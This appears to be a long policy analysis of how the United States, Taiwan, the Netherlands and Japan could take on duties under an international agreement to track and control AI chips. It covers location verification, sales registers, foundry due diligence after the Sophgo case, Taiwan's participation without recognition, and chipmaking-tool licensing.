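If a chip replies within 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometers of the server that queried it. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Frankfurt. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Germany from China,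 but not Singapore from Johor Bahru in Malaysia.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software infers processors' locations from server data and signal delay, and already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export compliance programs that will require "neoclouds" outside the United States to run the software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, and the software's current coverage is small. Even if every tracked processor equaled ten H100s, the total would be less than a twentieth of what Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce in 2026.

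Software of this kind works only if the owner cooperates, and a smuggler won't install it. A missing reply therefore has to trigger an inquiry, which requires someone to have a list of the chips that should be replying.

Stronger functions need years of development. A chip could require new permission every few weeks to run at full speed, so a stolen chip would eventually slow down. It could also keep a signed record of its work that would show an inspector whether it had helped train a very large model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, favors this kind of attestation, along with limits on the computing power available to work without it. But the circuits for these functions would have to withstand an owner with a laboratory and unlimited physical access, and designers can add them only to future chips.

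Chips already sold will remain a gap. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and nobody retires old chips. If every new chip has the function, the share of the stock that has it after *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*)

The proportion improves to half after one year and three-quarters after two. But the old chips still exist, and even one percent of NVIDIA's expected output for 2026 would fill two clusters of 100,000 H100s each.

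Buyers may also distrust the function. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, and the company publicly rejected both backdoors and remote "kill switches." A duty limited to reporting location, with code the other chip states could examine, would be easier to defend than one that let Washington turn off a customer's data center. But it would be less effective, because a chip reported in the wrong place would keep working until somebody acted on the report.

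#### The Chip Security Act

As of December 4, 2026, no US statute required AI chips to have a location function. The leading proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism for detecting diverted chips.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. The tracking requirement NVIDIA announced on November 30, 2026 makes his account more believable, at least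 for the software version of tracking.

The Chip Security Act may require less than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, read the version that a House committee passed in March and points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that location signals are only one of several mechanisms it permits. Commerce could choose "periodic" audits instead, and a data center that knows the date of an audit can hide or borrow chips beforehand. A duty written for the chip states should require audits at random times.

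The quoted text also applies only to chips that leave the United States or move within a foreign country. That scope is natural for export control, but for AI safety it leaves out chips that stay in the United States, the country with the most chips.

### A register of first sales

A register would list each chip's identity key, model, buyer, delivery address and operator. Designers already have much of this information, and the government could require it quickly. But many chips go first to companies that build servers, so the register would have to track each chip to its first operator.

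NVIDIA can evidently learn more than its direct buyers' names. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that NVIDIA now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. It can also take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. NVIDIA declined to comment, but if the report is right, a supplier with scarce chips can obtain by contract much of the information a register needs. The same contracts could forbid resale without notice. The supplier's leverage will weaken if chips become plentiful.

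Resale and false buyers are the register's main weakness. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that NVIDIA's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers with the company's chips were being smuggled into China.

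*The Closing Window* warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and predicts that tracking new production will be considerably easier than finding chips already sold. A register should therefore start now with new chips rather than wait for an inventory of old ones.

Government approval doesn't guarantee that the named buyer is genuine, so someone has to visit the buyer's address. The Commerce Department cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, though the company had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm, according to a New York Times investigation described in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026).

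Even an accurate address doesn't show who is using a chip over the internet. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 partly addresses this. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centers count together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a cluster.

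A safety agreement could use the same threshold and rule on linked sites, but it would have to apply them to customers of every nationality, because a careless laboratory is no safer if its headquarters is in California or London.

### Licensing design software

Software licensing applies at an earlier stage of chip production than any other American measure, and it is the easiest to start because the US government can write to three software companies. Since August 2022, the government has also controlled software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the structure used in the newest manufacturing processes.

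The United States tried a much broader restriction in 2025. In late May, the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA that they needed licenses to sell design software to China. Synopsys stopped sales there and withdrew its financial forecast. The department canceled the restriction at the beginning of July under a trade truce. In return, China agreed to ease its limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many other products.

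The control on chip design software lasted five weeks, which was too short to find out whether Chinese designers could manage without the software. But it showed that Washington could impose the control almost overnight and would trade it for something unrelated to AI. South Korea would have little reason to give up memory sales under an agreement if the United States could drop its own control in the next tariff negotiation. The United States should therefore owe the other members notice, and perhaps a vote, before it relaxes a duty that theirs depend on.

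A complete ban would also affect companies that use the same programs to lay out chips for cars, phones and washing machines. A narrower duty would require the software companies to identify customers that are designing large AI processors and report them to the licensing authority. The software companies might have to ask customers what they are designing, because a customer usually keeps its design on its own computers.

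Over several years, a ban on supplying design software would probably make chip design slower and worse without preventing it. Installed copies keep working until their licenses expire, and pirates can break the license checks. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean offer substitutes for parts of the work, and a designer using SMIC's older kind of process doesn't need software for the newest one.

Foreign designers are a problem for the other American duties too. Huawei, for example, can leave out any security function that Washington requires of NVIDIA. US rules reach some foreign designers through the foundries that make their chips. A chipmaker or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted unless the company can show otherwise, for example by showing that an approved or authorized company designed it. The government extended a deadline in this scheme in April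 (Federal Register, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule then narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for designers who are neither approved nor authorized.

A safety agreement could use the same approach and let member foundries make large AI processors only if the design includes the agreed functions. That would cover a startup in London or Seoul, but not Huawei when SMIC makes its chips.

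### Specifications for inspectors

An inspector can't verify much by looking at a hall of 50,000 processors. The designer can supply the list of genuine identity keys, a way to check that the firmware is the signed version, and the power a rack should draw under load, which helps the inspector detect racks missing from the inventory. Designers already have all this and could share it within months.

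Inspectors would need much deeper access to verify a chip's own record of its work, because they would have to know how the recording circuit works and test whether an owner can make it record false information. Independent laboratories would need years to build that expertise, and no sensible government would accept the designer's word alone when the designer profits from each sale.

Sharing is risky because a leaked description of the security circuit would help attackers, and a leaked design would help competitors. But inspectors don't need the complete design. The agreement could give ordinary inspectors a testing device and the list of valid keys, and let a small joint laboratory examine the circuit under supervision. American specifications wouldn't cover Huawei chips, so inspectors would still need China's cooperation to check a data center full of them.

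### What the United States sells to China

American policy on chip sales has changed direction several times. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the government halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and cleared them three months later. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that handles export licenses, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips in the class of the faster H200 (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

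The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, include screening the buyer's remote users and leaving enough foundry capacity for American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. This cap protects American buyers better than it limits risk. If American customers had bought a million units of a chip, the cap would allow 500,000 in China, enough for five clusters of 100,000 chips each.

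Actual sales have been far smaller. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also restricting purchases. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licenses came in August. The American licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 units, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

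Those two allowances matter for a safety agreement even if the companies never used them fully. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so 200,000 of them would equal nearly a quarter of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s by early December, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

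The November rule tightened controls again. Besides covering remote access, it added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government had declined to enforce.

Congress may go further. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, approved attaching three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach them. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The other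 two bills are the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking tools. None of the three was law as of December 4.

### The charge of double standards

A Dutch or Japanese minister can usefully cite the American record. The United States has the widest powers of any chip state, yet in 2025 and 2026 it reopened the sale of two AI processors to China and arranged to collect money from those sales. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Meanwhile, the MATCH Act would give U.S. allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking tools with American ones, and would restrict the servicing of ASML and Tokyo Electron machines.

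Some Americans make the same complaint. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Washington answers that it never promised to stop all sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as spreading American technology for legitimate commerce while keeping others from exploiting sensitive technology against US security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in 2025 that selling China less than the best chips would keep its developers dependent on American products. The government can add that the H200 is an older chip and that sales came with conditions.

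James finds that Chinese-designed chips now dominate the Chinese market, which weakens the argument about dependence. The American side has a better argument based on the difference between chips and tools. A processor adds only its own computing power, while a lithography machine can help make new processors for a decade or more. A state could therefore reasonably allow some chip sales and still want stricter rules for tools.

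That difference supports strict tool rules for American companies as much as for Dutch ones, and it doesn't justify letting one government relax its controls alone. If the United States may license older chips under conditions, the Netherlands can ask to do the same with older DUV machines. An agreement should judge both exceptions by how much AI computing power each would add for the buyer over several years. Governments could use any money they collect from permitted chip sales to help cover the losses of allies that give up their own sales.

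### Enabler, developer and supplier of other parts

The United States would owe something even if it designed no chips, because the largest AI developers are based there. Gomes cites Epoch AI's finding that the country has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing performance in GPU clusters (large groups of processors used for AI), compared with about 15 percent for China.

The United States has separate duties as an enabler and as a developer. Registering chips, securing them and licensing design software are enabler duties, because they would remain if every American AI laboratory closed. Deciding how laboratories may train and test dangerous models and protect them from theft is a developer duty, because the country would still have to do it if it imported all its chips. The United States shouldn't be able to offer strict export licensing as a substitute for regulating its own laboratories,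 or the reverse.

The United States is both enabler and developer when NVIDIA sells chips to an American laboratory, a sale that needs no export license. A register that left out such domestic sales would omit most of the computing power in Epoch AI's count. The enabler duties should therefore apply wherever a chip goes, including to a data center in Virginia. The developer duties cover what the laboratory may do with it.

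The United States would have a conflict of interest, because it would supervise the companies that keep the register while also governing the register's largest users. The other chip states will want to see the American entries, or have an independent body check them, before they accept a report that nothing is missing. The US government may resist if the entries include military or intelligence data centers. It could let inspectors confirm the total number of chips at such a site without revealing what the chips are used for, but that would still be a serious concession.

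American companies also make etching, deposition and inspection tools, and Micron makes HBM. The United States owes the duties that go with those stages on the same terms as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

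## What Taiwan can owe for fabrication and packaging

An American register of first sales starts when a finished chip leaves its designer. TSMC makes most of those chips and can count them weeks or months earlier. It also makes chips for foreign designers who would not appear in an American register. Taiwan's main duties would therefore be to check who orders large processors and to count how many leave the factory.

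### What a foundry knows about an order

Customers have to deal with TSMC long before production, because their engineers need its confidential design rules to lay out a chip for a particular process. By the time a design file arrives, TSMC knows the customer's name, address and bank. It uses the file to make masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and then starts a batch of wafers. Technicians later probe each die and record which ones work. If TSMC also packages the chips, it knows how many processor dies and memory stacks go into each package, how many packages pass the final test, and where it ships them.

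The foundry knows much less about what the chips will do. The US Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that some contracts may forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and that performance can be hard to judge from the file anyway. The bureau preferred facts that a factory can verify, such as the manufacturing process and the approximate number of transistors.

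Taiwan's duties should depend on what its companies can find out. Before accepting an order for a large AI processor, a foundry should establish who owns the customer and where the chips are going. It should count the advanced dies and packages it makes for each designer and report the numbers to the Taiwanese government, which would pass them to the other members. If a customer fails the check, the government should forbid production. A company shouldn't have to refuse the order on its own authority, because it would lose the revenue and might face a lawsuit. Taiwanese law would also have to override contracts that keep a foundry from examining a design.

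Designers will object to the reports because order volumes reveal their sales plans to competitors and investors. Taiwan could address most of this objection by giving the other members quarterly totals and letting a small audit team see the records behind them.

### Why packages are easier to count than wafers

A draft treaty on AI production might well start with wafers, since everything else is made from them. But the number of processors that come from a wafer depends on the yield:

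processors = wafers started × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor

If TSMC starts 10,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each, and 70 percent of the dies work, it gets 420,000 good dies, enough for 210,000 two-die processors. If TSMC reported a yield of 65 percent, auditors would expect only 195,000 processors, and 15,000 could go missing without affecting the wafer count. Outsiders would struggle to prove the report wrong because yields change from month to month and foundries guard them closely.

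A count of finished packages doesn't depend on the yield, and auditors can check it against the memory suppliers' records. If each of the 210,000 processors holds eight stacks of HBM, TSMC must have received about 1.68 million stacks, plus some for packages that failed. A large discrepancy would give auditors a reason to visit.

Packaging also distinguishes AI processors from phone chips. AI designers take most of TSMC's CoWoS packaging but only a small part of its advanced wafers, and Epoch AI notes that they could get more wafers by outbidding other customers. AI production could therefore grow considerably without any increase in total wafer output. Wafer counts should become more informative about AI production as processors such as Rubin move to the 3-nanometer process, because Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of advanced capacity.

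But a package count misses any die that leaves the foundry bare and goes to another company for packaging. It may also miss processors that use ordinary memory and don't need CoWoS, like about half of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Taiwan would have to count bare advanced dies that leave the foundry as well, and apply the same duty to its independent packaging companies, such as ASE. Auditors could then compare the two ends of the process:

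good dies = dies packaged + dies in stock + dies shipped bare + recorded scrap

Nuclear inspectors use a similar balance for uranium and plutonium. It would be less exact for chips because so many dies fail, but requiring a foundry to account for its scrap would make a large order harder to hide.

### The Sophgo order

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die made by TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The die matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered from TSMC, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it on to TSMC, according to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*.

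TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, Sophgo said it had no direct business links with Huawei and sent TSMC a report meant to clear itself.

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies by then and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip*, which relays a Reuters report, puts the total at nearly 3 million. Even 2 million dies would be enough for a million two-die processors before packaging losses, or about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

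The dies remained useful long after TSMC cut Sophgo off. In October 2025, TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies and an older type of HBM in several samples of Huawei's later Ascend 910C (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025).

The US Commerce Department investigated TSMC, and Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that a settlement could cost the company $1 billion or more, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. A billion dollars would be about 1 percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue, but losing access to American tools is a far more serious threat. No settlement has been publicly reported.

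TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei, and the die it made for Sophgo closely resembled that chip. If foundries had been required to compare each new large design with their archives of chips made for restricted customers, TSMC might have caught the order before making the first wafer. A resemblance wouldn't prove that a design came from a restricted customer, since many companies license the same design blocks. A careful smuggler could also change the layout to avoid a match, but that takes time and can lower the yield, which makes evasion more expensive.

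### The American rule for foundries

In January 2025 the US government responded with the foundry due diligence rule, which created the presumption that an advanced logic chip is restricted. The presumption covers chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or anything newer, and the original rule gave foundries and packaging companies three ways to overcome it:

1. The US government has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorized" because it has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of certain other countries, has no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and lets the foundry report on its orders.
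2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company packages the chip and makes the same statement.

The limit for chips without HBM rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The first lists had 24 approved packaging companies and 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, Google's parent Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek.

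The foundry multiplies the area of each advanced logic die in the package by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, then adds the results. At an illustrative 90 million transistors per square millimeter, a 300-square-millimeter die has 27 billion transistors and would pass, but a package with two of them has 54 billion and would fail. The foundry can't make this calculation if it sells bare dies and doesn't know how many the customer will join together, so the rule depends on a trusted packager.

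In guidance from 2023, the United States told foundries to investigate chips that had HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limit. A bare die also has no memory attached, so the 2023 guidance might not have applied to the Sophgo order.

The 2025 rule would probably have stopped that order, even if the paperwork had appeared to be in order. Sophgo was a Chinese company, so it couldn't have become an authorized designer. At the same illustrative density, the 665-square-millimeter dies in Huawei's processor of that period would have about 60 billion transistors each, twice the limit.

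A smuggler's obvious next step is to order through a company that appears to come from a permitted country. Foundries therefore have to complete a form with 21 questions about each authorized designer. The questions cover whether the designer exists (for example, whether it has a website and a valid address), who owns and manages it, and whether there are signs of a front company, such as an order too large for the firm or a payment from an uninvolved third country. The foundry must investigate any unresolved "yes" before going ahead. Ownership matters wherever the customer is, because US license rules also cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. US guidance confirmed this in May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes.

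Most of the form tests whether a company looks legitimate on paper. A patient smuggler can set up a website, an email address and a plausible office, so a Taiwanese duty should also include a visit to the customer and a check on where its money comes from.

The rule requires foundries to report quarterly on each authorized designer's products and quantities, but not on approved designers such as NVIDIA. This gap hardly matters for export control, because the reports are meant to expose Chinese orders placed under false names and the government had little reason to collect figures on companies it already trusted. A safety agreement would need those figures most of all, because approved designers account for most of the world's AI computing power.

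#### Stricter rules in November 2026

The class of authorized designers was meant to be temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to apply for full approval from April to December 31, 2026. A designer that applies after that date can count as authorized for only 180 days.

Morrison Foerster explains that the options the November rule leaves to designers in neither class depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports that Washington sharply narrowed the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies in third countries.

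TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to Chinese customers within days of the new rule, while applying for American licenses. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, which draws on the *Financial Times* and *Nikkei Asia*, says that TSMC also held back deliveries to some designers outside China. The rule ended an exemption for chips designed for other uses, such as phones. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, notes that the rule covers decade-old processes and threatens supplies of chips for televisions and cars.

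The pause shows how quickly a foundry can act on a refusal. It also shows the harm a loose definition can do. Taiwan could reasonably accept a duty to refuse orders for large AI processors but reject one that also covers television chips.

### Taiwan's own export law

American law applies to TSMC's factories in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* notes that under the December 2024 version of the rule, practically every chip counts as American in origin, because factories everywhere use American machines. Taiwan could leave control of these chips to the United States, but the other chip states would then be relying on a rule that the US government can change at will.

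Under Taiwan's own Foreign Trade Act, a company needs a permit to export anything on the list of strategic high-tech commodities, which includes many of the dual-use goods that other countries control. The government can also list particular buyers. CSIS found in March 2025 that no American ally had publicly used such powers against Chinese AI and chip companies. It also found that no ally, with the partial exception of Taiwan, had controls on advanced chips that applied to China as a whole.

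Taiwan went further in June 2025, when its International Trade Administration added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, along with about 600 other entities from several countries. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to send listed goods to either company. The decision gave Taiwan its own legal basis for refusing Huawei, and that basis would remain if the United States dropped its controls in a trade deal. But the listing wouldn't have stopped the Sophgo order, because Huawei's name wasn't on the order.

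Since 2022, Taiwan's National Security Act has allowed prison sentences of up to 12 years for passing core technologies to hostile foreign powers. The law helps prevent other countries from copying TSMC's process, but it doesn't require TSMC to disclose how many processors it makes.

To take on duties under an AI chip agreement, Taiwan would need to require customer checks, quarterly counts and access for auditors in its own law. It could copy much of the American rule, including the transistor formula and the questions about customers, and apply the reporting duty to every designer. TSMC already collects most of this information for the US government or its own production planning, so the additional cost should be modest.

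### How Taiwan could join without recognition

Only about a dozen governments recognize Taiwan as a state, and the other four chip states are not among them. Those four might refuse to sign a treaty alongside Taiwan, even though an agreement without TSMC would not cover most advanced AI chips. Governments have dealt with similar problems in nuclear inspections, trade and fishing.

#### Nuclear safeguards

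In December 1971, Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded an agreement on inspecting Taiwan's nuclear material. That month, the agency's board recognized Beijing as the representative of China. The inspections continued anyway, and the agency treats its dealings with the Taiwanese authorities as nongovernmental. When China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it declared Taiwan's earlier signature and ratification illegal and void, but the inspectors kept working.

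For chips, Taiwan could make a similar agreement with the United States and whatever body carries out the inspections. This would give inspectors a clear right of entry without requiring the Netherlands or Japan to sign anything with Taipei. In the nuclear case, much depended on Washington, which supplied reactor fuel and was Taiwan's main protector. American pressure, rather than inspections, ended Taiwan's secret weapons research in 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist had passed information to American intelligence.

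Taiwan would have no vote in a body it joined this way. The United States would also be a less neutral partner than it was for nuclear material, because American companies are TSMC's largest customers and the US government wants TSMC to make more of its chips in the United States.

#### Trade

Taiwan has been a full member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since January 2002, when it joined as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, three weeks after China. The WTO admits any customs territory with full autonomy over its external trade, so members didn't have to decide whether Taiwan was a state. A chip agreement could use the same rule, which would give Taiwan a vote and the right to bring complaints.

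A trade agreement can easily cover export licenses, but it is less suited to placing foreign inspectors in factories. WTO law also limits what Taiwan can agree to, because it generally forbids export bans. If China complained about a refusal to supply chips, Taiwan would probably have to invoke the exception for essential security interests. China brought such a case against the American chip controls in December 2022.

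#### Fishing

Taiwan has one of the world's largest distant-water fishing fleets, and an agreement to conserve tuna would achieve little without it. The convention that set up the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission therefore created the category of "fishing entity." A fishing entity that accepts the convention's duties in writing can take part in the commission's decisions, and its disputes with other members can go to arbitration. Taiwan participates as Chinese Taipei, and China is also a member.

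Fisheries bodies have also enforced their rules against Taiwan. In 2005 the commission for Atlantic tuna, where Taiwan had less than full membership, cut Taiwan's 2006 quota of bigeye tuna by roughly 70 percent because of violations by its fleet. Taiwan then scrapped many of its large tuna boats. A government can evidently have real obligations in a body whose members don't recognize it.

A "chip-producing entity" could work the same way. The treaty would define it as an authority that effectively controls factories making AI chips or their components. Taiwan would accept the duties in writing, vote on technical rules and go to arbitration if another member accused it of a default.

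#### Duties on the company

The other states could bypass the Taiwanese government and place duties on TSMC. The American foundry rule already does this, and toolmaking states could add similar conditions to their export licenses. A contract between TSMC and an inspection body could cover counting and audits.

A contract with TSMC would be the quickest method, but it would give Taiwan duties without a say in the arrangement. It would also be hard to enforce if the government in Taipei told TSMC to break it, and it wouldn't cover other Taiwanese companies. TSMC would have to refuse its own customers with no public authority taking responsibility for the decision.

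The fishing model suits membership best, because it combines binding duties with a vote and was designed for a participant that the others needed to include. Negotiating it would take years. In the meantime, Taiwan could pass its own law on customer checks and counting, and make an inspection agreement with the United States through the nominally private offices that the two governments have used since they broke off relations in 1979. They signed a trade agreement that way in 2023.

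### Beijing's objection and Taiwan's interest

Beijing would probably object that Taiwan is part of China and has no right to accept international duties of its own. It could also accuse the other members of breaking their commitments on one China. A neutral name for Taiwan and a clause saying that participation doesn't affect anyone's legal position would help, as they have elsewhere. Taiwan's politicians would lose support for accepting such a name, because many of their voters dislike it.

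China would also object to the purpose of the agreement if it looked like another way to hold back Chinese AI. Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that considered joining the American controls, according to CSIS. In 2022 the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China "won't just swallow this." The agreement would be easier to defend if Taiwan checked every large order the same way and refused customers of any nationality for concealing who they were or breaking safety rules. This wouldn't satisfy Beijing while Huawei remained on Taiwan's list, but it would give China a reason to consider joining later. China has accepted Taiwan's presence in the WTO and fisheries bodies when it wanted the benefits of membership itself.

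Taiwan has a further reason to be careful, because many Taiwanese see the chip industry as a "silicon shield." A war that stopped TSMC would damage economies everywhere, including China's, but a Chinese government determined to take the island might accept that damage. A captured factory would be of little use to China because it would soon be in trouble without foreign tools, parts and engineers, but the war would be no less damaging for everyone else.

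If the shield does work, a broad duty to refuse Chinese orders could weaken it by giving China less to lose. That is another argument for limiting refusals to large AI processors and letting TSMC keep making ordinary chips for Chinese phones and cars. If Taiwan helped count the world's AI processors, however, other governments would have one more reason to care what happens to it.

The other members worry about relying on factories within range of Chinese missiles, because a blockade could end both the supply of chips and the best count of them. They will want more capacity elsewhere, but Taiwan's policy is to keep TSMC's newest process at home and its foreign plants at least a generation behind. Taiwan is unlikely to accept a duty that speeds up the move abroad unless it gets something comparable in return, such as firmer security commitments.

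Taiwan has also tried using chips to defend its diplomatic status. In September 2025 it announced that it would require permits for exports of many chips to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office and told it to leave the capital. Taiwan suspended the plan within days, when South Africa asked for talks. Its partners could fairly insist that it never use its duties under an AI agreement this way.

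## What the Netherlands and Japan can owe for chipmaking tools

Taiwan can check TSMC's orders, but it has no say over orders placed with SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI processors in China and would never admit a Taiwanese auditor. SMIC makes those processors with Dutch, Japanese and American tools, so the Netherlands and Japan have some influence over its production.

A chipmaking tool needs different rules from a chip because it keeps producing for a decade or more. As an illustration, suppose an immersion DUV scanner, which sharpens its image with a film of water between lens and wafer, exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time. It would make about 1.4 million exposures a year. If an advanced wafer needs 40 exposures, the scanner could handle 35,000 wafers a year. At 20 working processors per wafer, that is enough for 700,000 processors a year, nearly half of what Epoch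 AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The scanner would need a whole factory around it to produce them.

Tools are also much easier to track than chips. ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP based on data from the five largest toolmakers. A smuggler can hide a processor in a suitcase, but shipping an EUV machine takes three Boeing 747s, McGuire (2025) told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation*. Tools also need constant servicing (repair, calibration, spare parts and software updates), so their makers stay in contact with the factory.

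The Netherlands and Japan could therefore be responsible for licensing the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools, keeping a register of installed machines that records moves and resales, and controlling the components other countries could use to build their own tools.

### The tools and their makers

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine fires a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin. The droplets turn into plasma that gives off EUV light, and mirrors direct this light onto the wafer. Only ASML makes these machines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines produce their light with a gas laser and focus it with lenses. ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, sell DUV machines, but of the two, only Nikon sells the immersion type that advanced chips need.

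Tokyo Electron sells etching, deposition and cleaning tools as well as resist-coating tracks. It competes with Japan's Screen in tracks and with America's Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. Another Japanese company, Lasertec, makes machines that inspect EUV masks for defects, which a scanner would otherwise print on every chip.

Japanese companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo also make most of the advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings. Photoresist keeps for only months, so buyers can't stockpile it as they can scanners, and a cutoff would take effect sooner. But its makers can move production. In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licenses for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis that found Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea. Any Japanese obligation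 on photoresist would therefore have to cover Japanese-owned plants abroad.

The American role goes beyond the tools that American companies sell. McGuire, who favors tighter controls, says the advanced machines from both ASML and Tokyo Electron contain parts that only American firms make.

### Licensing sales

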